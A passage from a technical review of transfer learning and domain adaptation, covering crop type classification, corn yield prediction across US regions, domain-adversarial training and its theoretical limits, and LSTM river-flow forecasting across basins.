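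Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning For Few-Shot Time Series Crop Type Classification*, did include a target-only baseline. They pretrained a neural network on fields in Latvia, fine-tuned it on a few labelled fields per crop in neighbouring Estonia, and compared it with the same network trained only on the Estonian fields.

They also tested model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. It repeatedly picks a Latvian district, a few crops and a few fields of each. From the current weights θ, it takes one training step on those fields,

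θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the error on the chosen fields and α the size of the step. It then measures the error of θ′ on other fields of the same crops, and adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce that second error.

The table shows the results with up to 20 labels per crop. Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for chance agreement, so a score of 0 means no better than chance.

| Method | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy on crops found in both countries, without meadow |
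|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian labels only | 0.490 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning from Latvia | 0.365 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| MAML from Latvia | 0.507 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Ordinary fine-tuning shows clear negative transfer in overall accuracy, but 48% of Estonian fields are meadow, so always predicting "meadow" would score about as well as the target-only network. On the other shared crops, both methods that used Latvian data were about twice as accurate as that network. Reuss and colleagues had deliberately reduced the share of meadow in the Latvian training data, which probably made the fine-tuned network predict meadow too rarely. This is again an error in the overall level, here in how common a class is.

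With up to 500 labels per crop, fine-tuning from Latvia was worse than target-only training on both accuracy (0.575 against 0.632) and kappa (0.48 against 0.53), while MAML remained slightly ahead. With 20 labels, adding Portuguese fields to the Latvian ones lowered MAML's accuracy from 0.507 to 0.452. Portugal has a different climate and growing season, and many of its crops don't occur in the Baltic countries.

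### Newer embeddings in Nigeria and India

In *Generalizability of Foundation Models*, Mammadov, Walther and colleagues (2026) trained models on newer embeddings to find cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, then applied them in Nigeria, which was absent from the source data. With AlphaEarth embeddings, the F1 for cocoa was 86.7% in Côte d'Ivoire and 96.0% in Ghana, but only 5.8% in Nigeria. Almost every place the model marked as cocoa in Nigeria was cocoa, but it found only 3% of the cocoa samples. As with the California income model in Puerto Rico, the model might still rank places well but have the wrong cutoff.

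They then trained each model on Nigerian labels, with and without the earlier training on the source countries. Negative transfer is defined by this comparison.

| Model | F1 with source training | F1 with Nigerian labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Image network with no pretraining | 88.4 | 46.8 |
| AlphaEarth | 95.7 | 92.5 |
| CROMA, a satellite foundation model | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| Network pretrained to estimate tree height | 89.1 | 91.3 |

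Adding the source countries' data nearly doubled the score of the network with no pretraining. It improved the scores of AlphaEarth and CROMA only a little and slightly lowered the score of the tree-height network. A model that has already learned general features from images around the world has less to gain from labelled cocoa farms in neighbouring countries.

The Nigerian labels were sparse only by the standards of image models. Before setting aside test areas, the researchers had 825 cocoa samples and more than 15,000 forest patches, which they selected automatically from a map of undisturbed forest. Without the forest patches, CROMA's F1 fell from 95.0% to 66.7% because it misclassified much of the forest as cocoa. Negative examples that are easy to collect can therefore matter more than source data.

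Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern between the United States and India. Without target labels, AlphaEarth kept only 16% to 28% of its within-region accuracy, while simple measures of seasonal greenness kept 60% to 93%. A model trained only on 50 labelled target fields for each of three crops had a macro F1 of 0.64 in one direction and 0.97 in the other. Pooling those fields with the source data lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.92, just as pooling did harm with the merged food surveys.

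AlphaEarth performs much better near where the training labels were collected. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on US counties held out of training, it scored 0.83, while the best simpler input scored 0.45. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) reports the same contrast in US farming tasks, including yield prediction. The embeddings were competitive when models were trained on local data, but they transferred less well than conventional satellite inputs.

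There is little reason to transfer a crop-type model to a region with enough local labels. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, found that roughly 3,000 samples per class were enough for a US area about 180 km across where maize and soybeans dominate. With too few labels, local training became unstable, and the minimum number needed varied with the region and its crops. They also found that fine-tuning remained reliable even between very different regions.

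## Corn and soybean yields: between US farming regions

Yield models can also fail to transfer within one country. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, trained models in each of seven US farming regions and tested them in all seven. The US Department of Agriculture defined the regions, which cover about 1,200 counties, and supplied the yield data.

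Chakravarty compared two neural networks. GNN-RNN uses only weather data. It summarises each county's weather, combines the summary with those of neighbouring counties, then processes several years in sequence to predict the yield. MMST-ViT uses both satellite images and weather data, and learns how much weight to give each part of the input. It took 31.5 hours to train, compared with 14 minutes for GNN-RNN. The data cover 2017 to 2022, and the test year was always 2022.

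The table gives GNN-RNN's root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) for corn, in bushels per acre. Ten bushels per acre is about 0.63 tonnes per hectare. Each row is a source region and each column a target region. The bold figures are for local models, which Chakravarty trained on earlier years in the target region.

| Trained in | EU | HL | MSP | NGP | NC | PG | SS |
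|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands (EU) | **26.7** | 38.9 | 43.6 | 32.9 | 22.3 | 97.4 | 41.8 |
| Heartland (HL) | 33.1 | **22.7** | 32.4 | 32.2 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Mississippi Portal (MSP) | 41.0 | 23.5 | **31.0** | 30.9 | 37.0 | 53.0 | 39.1 |
| Northern Great Plains (NGP) | 33.8 | 25.8 | 34.3 | **21.7** | 57.5 | 51.5 | 44.5 |
| Northern Crescent (NC) | 40.1 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 34.6 | **24.4** | 92.2 | 51.9 |
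| Prairie Gateway (PG) | 48.4 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 41.6 | 52.5 | **42.9** | 45.2 |
| Southern Seaboard (SS) | 42.1 | 29.9 | 39.5 | 41.5 | 32.4 | 53.4 | **25.1** |

Of the 84 transfers, 81 did worse than the local model. The corn model from the Eastern Uplands had more than twice the local model's error in the Prairie Gateway (97.4 against 42.9), but it beat the local model in the Northern Crescent (22.3 against 24.4). The only other corn transfer to beat the local model was from the Northern Crescent to the Mississippi Portal, by just half a bushel. The only soybean transfer to do so was from the Southern Seaboard to the Prairie Gateway, with an error of 11.2 against 11.7.

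These local models are a demanding baseline because they were trained on several years of yields from the target region, which a data-poor region doesn't have. The Mississippi Portal model's error in the Heartland was only 4% above the local model's, and it would probably beat a model trained on a dozen Heartland yields. Chakravarty didn't train local models on small samples, so the table doesn't show which transfers would help a region with few records.

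### Direction matters

All three successful transfers failed when the source and target regions were swapped. For corn, the Northern Crescent model's error in the Eastern Uplands was 50% higher than the local model's, and the Mississippi Portal model's error in the Northern Crescent was 52% higher. For soybeans, the Prairie Gateway model's error in the Southern Seaboard was 64% higher.

One possible reason is that a region with varied weather can include most of the conditions found in a more uniform region, while the uniform region covers only part of the varied region's range. Chakravarty didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't use a single measure of how similar two regions are to predict which way a model will transfer.

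Raw errors can also make transfer look asymmetric when it is nearly symmetric. Between the Heartland and the Mississippi Portal, the corn error is 23.5 in one direction and 32.4 in the other. But yields in the Mississippi Portal are harder to predict even for a model trained there, and the transferred models are 4% and 5% worse than the local ones.

The choice of model also changes the results. Nine corn transfers beat the local model with MMST-ViT, compared with two with GNN-RNN, mostly because MMST-ViT's local models were poor. None of the nine had a lower error than GNN-RNN's local model for the same region. GNN-RNN's worst corn error, 97.4 for the transfer from the Eastern Uplands to the Prairie Gateway, fell to 59.3 with MMST-ViT. But for the transfer from the Heartland to the Prairie Gateway, MMST-ViT's error was 89.9, compared with 56.2 for GNN-RNN. Two of GNN-RNN's three successes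 recurred with MMST-ViT: corn from the Eastern Uplands to the Northern Crescent, and soybeans from the Southern Seaboard to the Prairie Gateway. Those two are less likely to be due to chance, although both were tested on only one year's weather.

### Why the Prairie Gateway is hard

Chakravarty gives several reasons for the failures in the Prairie Gateway. The region is semi-arid and varied, and its yield records are sparse. Many of its fields are irrigated, but the models have no data on irrigation. The satellite data also omit the red-edge bands of light, which reveal early stress in plants.

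Sparse records and missing bands make yields there hard to predict even for the local model, whose error is the highest of the seven for both crops. But they don't explain why a model from the Eastern Uplands does so much worse than the local one. Irrigation could better explain this gap, because it's an unrecorded variable of the kind that produces concept shift. A hot, dry July can ruin a crop that depends on rain but may do little harm to an irrigated one. The study didn't test this explanation by adding irrigation data.

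### Training on three regions at once

An analyst with no yield data from the target region can't know in advance which source region is best. Chakravarty also trained on three regions together, in three combinations. The table below compares GNN-RNN's corn errors from these combinations with those in the table above.

| Target | Three source regions | Error with all three | Errors with each one alone | Local model |
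|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands | PG, HL, MSP | 27.6 | 48.4, 33.1, 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Heartland | NC, PG, NGP | 27.8 | 41.7, 33.3, 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Northern Great Plains | PG, SS, MSP | 32.1 | 41.6, 41.5, 30.9 | 21.7 |

In the Eastern Uplands, the combined model beat all three single-source models and came within 4% of the local model. In the other two target regions, it was slightly worse than the best single-source model and clearly better than the remaining two. The soybean results showed the same pattern. Combining several regions is therefore a reasonable way to avoid relying on a very bad source, although three cases are too few to say how often it works.

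### Feature alignment with an opponent

Chakravarty suggests domain-adversarial training as one possible remedy. This is a kind of feature alignment, and it needs inputs from the target region but no yields. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed it for classifying images and product reviews. The network has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns a county's weather and satellite data into a list of features.
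- The yield predictor estimates the yield from those features.
- The domain classifier guesses the county's region, as in DISDE, but from these features instead of the raw inputs.

If the domain classifier can do no better than guess, the features have much the same distribution in both regions. Training therefore adjusts the classifier to guess well and the extractor to make it guess badly. At the same time, the extractor has to keep whatever the yield predictor needs. Write L_yield for the prediction error on source counties and L_region for the domain classifier's error on counties from both regions. The objective is

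L_yield − λ L_region,

where λ sets the importance of alignment. Training looks for extractor and predictor weights that make this as small as possible and classifier weights that make it as large as possible. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's weights make it largest when its own error is smallest.

Neural networks normally learn by computing a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the error, and then moving every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For the extractor's weights θ, with step size μ, the update here is

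θ ← θ − μ (∂L_yield/∂θ − λ ∂L_region/∂θ).

An ordinary network would add the two gradients, and the features would become easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues get the minus sign by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. When data pass forward through the network, the layer leaves the features unchanged. When the gradient passes back, the layer multiplies it by −1. The classifier's own weights still get the normal gradient, so one standard training run can improve the classifier and push the extractor against it. (Other methods align features without an opponent, for example by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one region's records onto the other's.)

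### From the Great Plains to the eastern forests

Ma and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to crop yields, in *An adaptive adversarial domain adaptation approach for corn yield prediction* (2021). They divided the Corn Belt counties into two ecological regions, the humid Eastern Temperate Forests and the Great Plains, which have hotter summers and frequent droughts. Their model used satellite measures of vegetation and a season's weather to predict yields, and they tested it on the years 2016 to 2019.

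For yes-or-no outcomes, L_yield and L_region are errors of the same type and similar size, but yield is a quantity, so L_yield is a squared error whose size depends on the units. An error of one tonne per hectare adds 1 to L_yield if yields are measured in tonnes per hectare, and about 250 if they are measured in bushels per acre. L_region is about 0.69 in both cases when the domain classifier is guessing. A fixed λ could therefore make alignment dominate the training or have almost no effect, depending on the units.

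The team's model, ADANN, adjusts λ during training. It multiplies λ by the current ratio of the two errors, which cancels the units. It also raises λ gradually from zero, so the extractor learns something about yields before alignment begins to matter.

*Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the results by year. The table shows the average R² over the four years.

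| Model | Plains → forests | Forests, local | Forests → plains | Plains, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial, fixed λ | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ADANN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Without any yield data from the target region, ADANN came close to the best local models. When transferred from the forests to the plains, its RMSE averaged 1.20 tonnes per hectare, compared with 1.83 for the random forest and 1.07 for the local version of ADANN. The direction of transfer mattered here too, as the random forest's R² fell by only 0.04 from the plains to the forests but by 0.32 from the forests to the plains.

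Alignment at a fixed strength was much less reliable. When transferred from the plains to the forests, the adversarial model with a fixed λ did worse than the unadapted random forest in three of the four years, and a team without yield data from the target region could not have detected this.

The size of the gains is uncertain. *County-Level Corn Yield Prediction with Deep Learning* (Ma, 2023) repeated a similar comparison, and the random forest's R² for transfer from the forests to the plains in 2019 was 0.59 instead of 0.19. In that run, the fixed-λ model beat the random forest from the plains to the forests in three years out of four. ADANN beat both models in every year and direction in both sets of results, so its first place is more certain than the size of its lead. Neither comparison includes a model trained on a few target yields, which might have been an easier solution.

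### The bound behind alignment

Ganin and colleagues based their method on the error bound from the first section, which applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any model h in a given family,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + J.

The divergence d measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two regions. Two models in the family may disagree at different rates in the two regions, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates across all pairs of models. J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family achieves.

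To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves J. When h is wrong about a target field, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. They can disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* sum to J, so combining these inequalities gives the bound.

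An analyst can measure the source error directly and use a domain classifier to estimate the divergence without any target outcomes. In the approximation that Ganin and colleagues describe, a classifier with error rate e gives a divergence of 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 if it's always right and 0 if it's wrong half the time. Adversarial training lowers the source error and the divergence. J depends on the features, which alignment changes, yet many applications assume that J is small.

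The divergence and J are the same whichever region is the source, so the bound can't explain why transfer works from the Eastern Uplands to the Northern Crescent but fails in the opposite direction.

### Two states with opposite responses to rain

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which alignment makes a model fail on a solvable problem. In an invented farming version, a model uses only rainfall to predict whether a field's harvest will be good or poor. State A is dry. Its fields are spread evenly between 200 and 400 mm of rain, and those with more than 300 mm have a good harvest. State B is wet and its soils drain badly. Its fields get between 600 and 800 mm, and those with less than 700 mm have a good harvest.

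The rule "good between 300 and 700 mm" is right for every field in both states, so J is 0. But a model trained only in state A can fit its training data without learning the upper limit. If it learns "good above 300 mm", it predicts a good harvest everywhere in state B and is wrong about half the fields there.

Replacing each field's rainfall with its difference from the state average aligns the two states. The differences are spread evenly from −100 to +100 mm in both, so the domain classifier does no better than chance at telling them apart. The model learns from state A that wetter-than-average fields have good harvests. In state B, those fields have poor harvests and the drier ones have good harvests, so the model is wrong about every field.

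No other rule based on the aligned feature would solve the problem. A field in A and a field in B with the same value always have opposite harvests, so any rule that is right about one is wrong about the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 1 for every rule, and J has risen from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Source error | ½d | J | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
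| Rainfall in mm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference from state average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the sign reversed in state B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is also a perfect alignment, and with it the model is right about every field. The domain classifier does equally badly with both alignments, and both have zero source error, so rainfall data from both states and harvests from state A can't show which is better. In this simple example, the harvest of a single field in state B would show which one is right.

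In the original example, the two states share no rainfall values, and alignment makes the same feature value predict opposite harvests. With concept shift, the conflict exists before any alignment. If both states had the same range of rainfall and differed only in unrecorded drainage, d would already be 0 and J would be 1.

Real maize yields show a milder version of this reversal. Li, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive rainfall leads to maize yield loss*, studied US county yields from 1981 to 2016 and measured rainfall relative to each county's own average, much like the aligned feature above. Exceptionally wet seasons lowered yields by 17% on average, but the effect was positive in some regions and negative in others. The losses were significant in cooler areas with poorly drained soils. Chakravarty lists region-specific normalisation as another possible remedy, but for rainfall this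 could remove the information that separates a helpful amount from a harmful one.

### When average outcomes differ

Alignment can also do harm when the two regions respond to rain in the same way. If the features have the same distribution in both regions, so do the predictions. Suppose 80% of source fields and 40% of target fields have a good harvest. A perfectly aligned model predicts "good" equally often in both regions, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. If it makes no errors in the source, it is wrong about at least 40% of target fields. When the model predicts yield as a quantity, perfect alignment makes its average prediction the same in both regions. If average yields differ, this guarantees an offset like the ones between African countries.

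Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit of this kind on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when outcomes are distributed differently in the two regions. ADANN's good results suggest that yields were distributed similarly enough in the two halves of the Corn Belt for alignment to work there, but the method could not check this.

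The harm can appear late in training. Zhao and colleagues trained adversarial networks to recognise handwritten and printed digits across three collections whose digit frequencies differed. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. An analyst without target labels would see only the improvement on the source and keep training.

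Ma also recognised that aligned features can lose information about yields, and proposed replacing the domain classifier with a pair of yield predictors for each source region. The two predictors learn from the same data but start from different weights. Training first pushes their predictions apart on target counties while keeping both accurate in the source region, which reveals the target counties that the source data don't cover well. It then adjusts the extractor to bring the predictions back together. This method outperformed ordinary adversarial training in tests between US states, between ecological regions, and from the Corn Belt to Argentina. But the predictors still learn only from source yields, so they can agree and both be wrong. In the two-state example, both would wrongly predict good harvests for all the wetter fields of state B.

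## River flow: from well-gauged basins to poorly gauged ones

River forecasting provides some of the best evidence that source data can help. The models predict a river's daily flow past a gauge from the weather over the gauge's basin, the land that drains to it. Most stretches of river have never had a gauge, and existing gauges are mostly on large rivers and in developed regions, as Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning global river system hydrodynamics with a topology-informed foundation model*.

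### Predicting a day's flow from a year of weather

A typical model predicts one day's flow from the previous 365 days of weather and from fixed attributes of the basin, such as elevation, soils and forest cover. It needs a long weather history because water can take months to reach the gauge; snow that falls in December, for example, may not enter the river until May.

Most of these models are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and keeps a set of numbers, called memory cells, which it updates each day. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, give the update for each cell as

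memory today = f × memory yesterday + i × g.

Here g is new information computed from the day's weather and the network's previous output. The "gates" f and i are numbers between 0 and 1, where f sets how much old memory to keep and i sets how much new information to add. A third gate sets how much of the memory affects the predicted flow. The value in one cell might track the snowpack, growing on cold, wet days and shrinking in a thaw. The network learns the weights behind its gates from the flow records, so nobody has to program this behaviour.

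Hydrologists score predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which is R² calculated over the days of one river's test period:

NSE = 1 − Σ(actual flow − predicted flow)² / Σ(actual flow − mean actual flow)²

Studies usually report the median score across basins, because a few rivers with nearly constant flow can have very large negative scores that dominate the mean.

Kratzert and colleagues use a similar scale for training. They divide each squared error by approximately the variance of the flow in that basin. Without this step, an error of a fifth of the usual variation would count 100 times as much in a river that varies by 5 mm a day as in one that varies by 0.5 mm. (Flow is in millimetres, like rain, because it is divided by the basin's area.) They also add a small constant to the divisor so that the error measure doesn't become extremely large in rivers whose flow is almost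 constant.

### How attributes turn concept shift into covariate shift

Hydrologists have traditionally fitted a separate model to each basin because two basins can respond very differently to the same storm. Suppose 30 mm of rain produces 20 mm of flow in a basin with clay soil and 5 mm in a sandy one. If rain is the model's only input, this difference is concept shift. If the model also receives the soil type, one rule can cover both basins. Two regions may still have different proportions of clay and sand, but that is only covariate shift. Soil type supplies a missing variable, as English proficiency was meant to do in the census data.

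Transfer works only if the source contains basins like the target. A network trained only on basins with clay soils can't learn how sandy basins behave, so a source set needs variety as well as size. A varied set can also help a basin that has its own records, because other basins show how it might respond to weather missing from those records.

Kratzert and colleagues trained one network on 531 US basins, using 27 attributes of each basin. In their version of the LSTM, the attributes alone determine the input gate. Each basin therefore has its own pattern of active memory cells, and the rule connecting weather to flow varies with the attributes. The network outperformed conventional hydrological models, including those fitted to each basin individually.

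In *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019), adding basin attributes to an LSTM's inputs raised its median NSE on US basins from 0.59 to 0.73. The number of basins where it did no better than predicting the mean flow fell from 28 to two.

In basins with flow records, the attributes may mainly help the network identify each basin, so that improvement doesn't prove that the network learned how soil or slope affects a river. In the same experiment, the researchers replaced the attributes with a learned label for each site, and the median was again 0.73. *Regionalization in a global hydrologic deep learning model* reports good results even with a list of random numbers for each basin. Satellite images can similarly reveal which country a maize field is in. Identifying the basin doesn't help the network predict flow in one that was absent from training.

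Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are deep learning models in hydrology entity aware?*, found that weather inputs contribute more than physical attributes to an LSTM's ability to generalise. They conclude that networks need more training data and better ways to use attributes. Recording an attribute makes it possible for a network to learn a general rule, but the network may still not learn it.

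Better descriptions of basins may help models transfer. *Basin2Vec* (Talha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to summarise maps of climate and terrain for 9,067 basins, without using any flow records. The network learned to give similar summaries to the same basin in different years and to basins that overlap. In US basins held out of training, an LSTM had a median NSE of 0.46 with these summaries, versus 0.07 with the usual 27 attributes. Leaving the basin's size and shape out of the summaries reduced the median NSE to 0.06.

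However, the 0.07 is suspiciously low. Kratzert and colleagues report that in their earlier work, an LSTM with attributes, tested only in basins left out of its training, did better on average than a conventional model fitted to each of those basins. Talha and colleagues may have used a weak version of the attribute-based model, which would exaggerate the advantage of their summaries.

### Early transfers between continents

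In 2021, two groups tested whether a network trained on US rivers could help predict flow on other continents. *Transfer learning to improve streamflow forecasts in data sparse regions* assembled Kenyan records with the same weather inputs and attributes as the US data. It tested an LSTM with and without US training, and with and without attributes, and found that transfer improved its predictions.

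The other group, hydrologists in China and the United States, trained an LSTM on 671 US basins and fine-tuned it in central Chile, Great Britain and south-western China. They compared the fine-tuned models with networks trained only on the target region. With one year of local records, fine-tuning raised the median NSE from 0.60 to 0.73 across 49 Chilean basins, from 0.57 to 0.62 across five Chinese ones and from 0.79 to 0.83 across 664 British ones. With four or five years of records, the gains were 0.04 or less, as one would expect if source data can replace only a limited number of local labels.

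Performance in Chile depended heavily on how much of the network was retrained. With one year of records, retraining only the parts that handle inputs and outputs gave a median of 0.73, while retraining every weight gave 0.65. In China, retraining every weight worked best. The group used the test scores to choose which version to report for each region, which makes transfer look slightly better than it would be in practice. They also left out Chile's deserts and glaciers, where LSTMs had done badly in preliminary tests.

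The variety of basins in the source region also mattered. For the Chilean basins with five years of records, the median was 0.87 with the US source, 0.84 with a British source and 0.83 with no source. The US basins cover a wider range of climates and landscapes, including more of the conditions found in Chile.

### Pre-training on 6,375 basins

Source sets have since become much larger. Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, trained an LSTM on 6,375 basins from Caravan, a public collection of flow records from around the world. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of 159 randomly chosen basins. They intended this approach for national forecasting agencies, which could download the global model and adapt it with records they don't want to share.

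For each of the 159 basins, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on a validation period. They repeated the procedure with eight global networks that had different random starting weights. An agency wouldn't have to repeat the initial training, which took 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

| Training data | Mean NSE | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| The one basin only | 0.358 | 0.541 |
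| All 6,375 basins | 0.473 | 0.583 |
| All 6,375 basins, then fine-tuned on the one | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The first row is the target-only baseline, and both networks with source data beat it. Even the unadapted global network did better than networks trained specifically for each river. (The single-basin scores cover only 147 of the basins, because the others had no records in the training period.)

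The 159 basins were among the 6,375, so the global network had already learned from their records and the second row doesn't show direct transfer. Fine-tuning gave those records more influence. A basin outside the collection would probably start from a lower score and might have more to gain. It would also probably have a shorter record, which makes fine-tuning riskier.

Basins where the global network did badly tended to gain most from fine-tuning, partly because a basin already scoring 0.9 has little room to improve. The initial score explained only 11% of the variation in gains, so an agency can't use it to predict reliably whether fine-tuning will help. Every country gained on average, with the largest gains in Brazil and the United States, where the global network had done worst. But fine-tuning made predictions worse in 22% of all combinations of basin and starting network, and in 14%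 of basins when results were averaged over the eight networks.

Ren and colleagues tested conditions closer to those in a data-poor region. Their model, GraphRiverCast, divides the world's rivers into 127,581 stretches. It passes information upstream and downstream between neighbouring stretches, so a gauge on one can improve predictions for others that have none. They first trained the model on flows simulated by a physics-based model, then fine-tuned it on measurements from some of the gauges in the Danube basin.

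With only 32 gauges, the pre-trained model had a median NSE of about 0.24 across all 325. The same model without pre-training scored about 0.03, and a pre-trained LSTM that ignores the connections between stretches of river scored about 0.09. The advantage of pre-training shrank with more gauges. The source was a worldwide simulation that included the Danube, so the model started with an approximate version of the target. Most regions lack dense gauge networks, but a global simulation covers them too.

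### From US rivers to managed rivers in the US and India

Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia (2025), in *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages*, report a much less successful transfer. Their source was 395 US basins with little human influence. The first target was 5,149 basins from the HYSETS collection, which also drain to points in the United States but include many with reservoirs, cities and irrigation. The second was 191 heavily managed basins in peninsular India.

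The target flows came from GloFAS, a physics-based flood forecasting system, rather than from river gauges, and the network was meant to be a fast substitute for that system. The scores therefore measure how closely the network matches GloFAS, and they could be different if its predictions were compared with gauge readings.

| Method | HYSETS, median NSE | India, median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | about 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
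| Fine-tuning | about 0.6 | far below direct transfer |
| Training from scratch on the target | about 0.7 | far below direct transfer |

On HYSETS, fine-tuning did better than direct transfer but worse than training from scratch. If the approximate medians are right, this is negative transfer. It isn't very surprising, because the target had 5,149 basins, 13 times as many as the 395 natural basins in the source, and the network could learn anything useful in the source data better from the target data.

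In India, direct transfer was the only method that worked. Dubey and colleagues attribute the failure of the other two to scarce data, heavily regulated rivers and widely spaced gauges. On average, the Indian basins contain twice as many reservoirs as the HYSETS basins and are about a sixth of the size, which suggests roughly 12 times as many reservoirs for the same area.

But training from scratch failed too, so the US source can't be the cause of the collapse. A fault in the training procedure may have contributed. Dubey and colleagues report that the training error went to minus infinity, which is impossible for a squared error. Their error measure also included an NSE term. NSE has no lower limit and can become hugely negative when a river's flow hardly varies, a problem that Kratzert and colleagues prevented by adding a constant. Sparse gauges also explain the collapse less directly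 than they seem to, because GloFAS simulates flow for every day whether or not a gauge exists.

A comparison within the United States also gives mixed support for large source sets. Networks trained on one of 18 regions had a median NSE of 0.88 in that region and 0.44 in the others, where a quarter of the scores were negative. A network trained on all 395 basins scored 0.62. It did better than a network from another region but worse than the local one, which is the opposite of what Ryd and Nearing found for single basins. Simulated flow may follow rules regular enough for a regional network to learn from a few basins.

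### Dams and withdrawals that the inputs omit

A network is still likely to have trouble with regulated rivers, where flow depends on reservoir storage and releases as well as weather. Suppose a storm produces 30 mm of flow above a dam. If the reservoir is half empty, it may hold all of that water, and the river downstream doesn't rise. If the reservoir is full, all 30 mm goes over the spillway. The weather and the basin's attributes can be the same in both cases, so the network can at best predict something in between, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. Weeks later, the operator may release water to farms during a dry spell, and the river rises without any rain.

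Withdrawals cause a similar problem. Farmers pump most when the weather is hot and dry, so a network trained on natural rivers will predict too much water when it is scarcest. Both problems are concept shift, because flow depends on reservoir levels and pumping that the data don't record. The usual US source basins make this worse. Researchers chose them for their low human impact, so a network trained on them has few examples of managed rivers to learn from.

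Fine-tuning can correct for a dam that follows a fixed calendar, since the flow records then contain a regular seasonal pattern. Neither fine-tuning nor a fixed attribute such as the number of dams can reveal how full the reservoir is today, although the attribute does indicate that the river won't behave naturally. Ren and colleagues list the omission of dams and reservoirs first among their model's limitations, and note that operators' decisions are often unavailable or recorded differently from region to region.

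The Limpopo basin in southern Africa has at least 345 dams. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, trained LSTMs on data from 53 gauges in the South African part of the basin. They used only local data, so their results show how well a model can perform without transfer from another region.

| Inputs | Median NSE | Gauges with NSE below 0 |
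|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | −0.378 | 41 |
| Rainfall and other weather | −0.694 | 36 |
| Weather and basin attributes | 0.109 | 16 |

Attributes helped here as well, but the best median score was barely better than that from predicting each river's mean flow. Dams are one likely reason. Others are that many of the rivers are dry for long periods, rainfall estimates for the region are uncertain, and the network received only 30 days of weather instead of a year. A pre-trained model would have plenty of room to improve on these results, but Tlhomole and colleagues didn't test one.

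They tested the missing-variable explanation at one gauge, just below Hartbeespoort Dam. Adding the dam's water level, estimated from satellite data, raised the NSE of a model trained on that gauge alone from 0.313 to 0.416. One gauge isn't enough to estimate how large the gain would be at other dams. But because the water level came from satellite data, the same method can be used where dam operators don't publish their releases.

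At the same gauge, the single-gauge models did better than those trained on the whole basin, scoring 0.313 against 0.006 with weather inputs only and 0.383 against 0.264 with attributes. Natural rivers usually show the reverse. A network that has to fit 53 gauges may average away the effect of one dam. The result suggests that borrowing from other basins is least useful where a local operator controls the flow.

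### When fine-tuning makes predictions worse

*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global model, built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, that shows how unevenly fine-tuning can work. The team pre-trained an LSTM on 18,588 basins with reconstructed weather for 1980 to 2019. Real forecasts depend on predicted weather, which has different errors from reconstructed weather, so the team fine-tuned the model on weather forecasts for 2016 to 2019 in the 2,010 basins with suitable records.

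This experiment changes the weather product but keeps the same rivers, so it isn't a transfer between regions. It does show what fine-tuning can do to a model that already works.

The researchers tested both versions with forecast weather in 2,003 basins from 2021 to 2024. The main measure was the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation between predicted and actual flow with errors in the average and the variability. A score of 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised the mean score from 0.21 to 0.44, but the median change was −0.013. Scores rose in 44.7% of basins. They rose by more than 0.1 in 17.7% of basins and fell by more than 0.1 in 22.7%.

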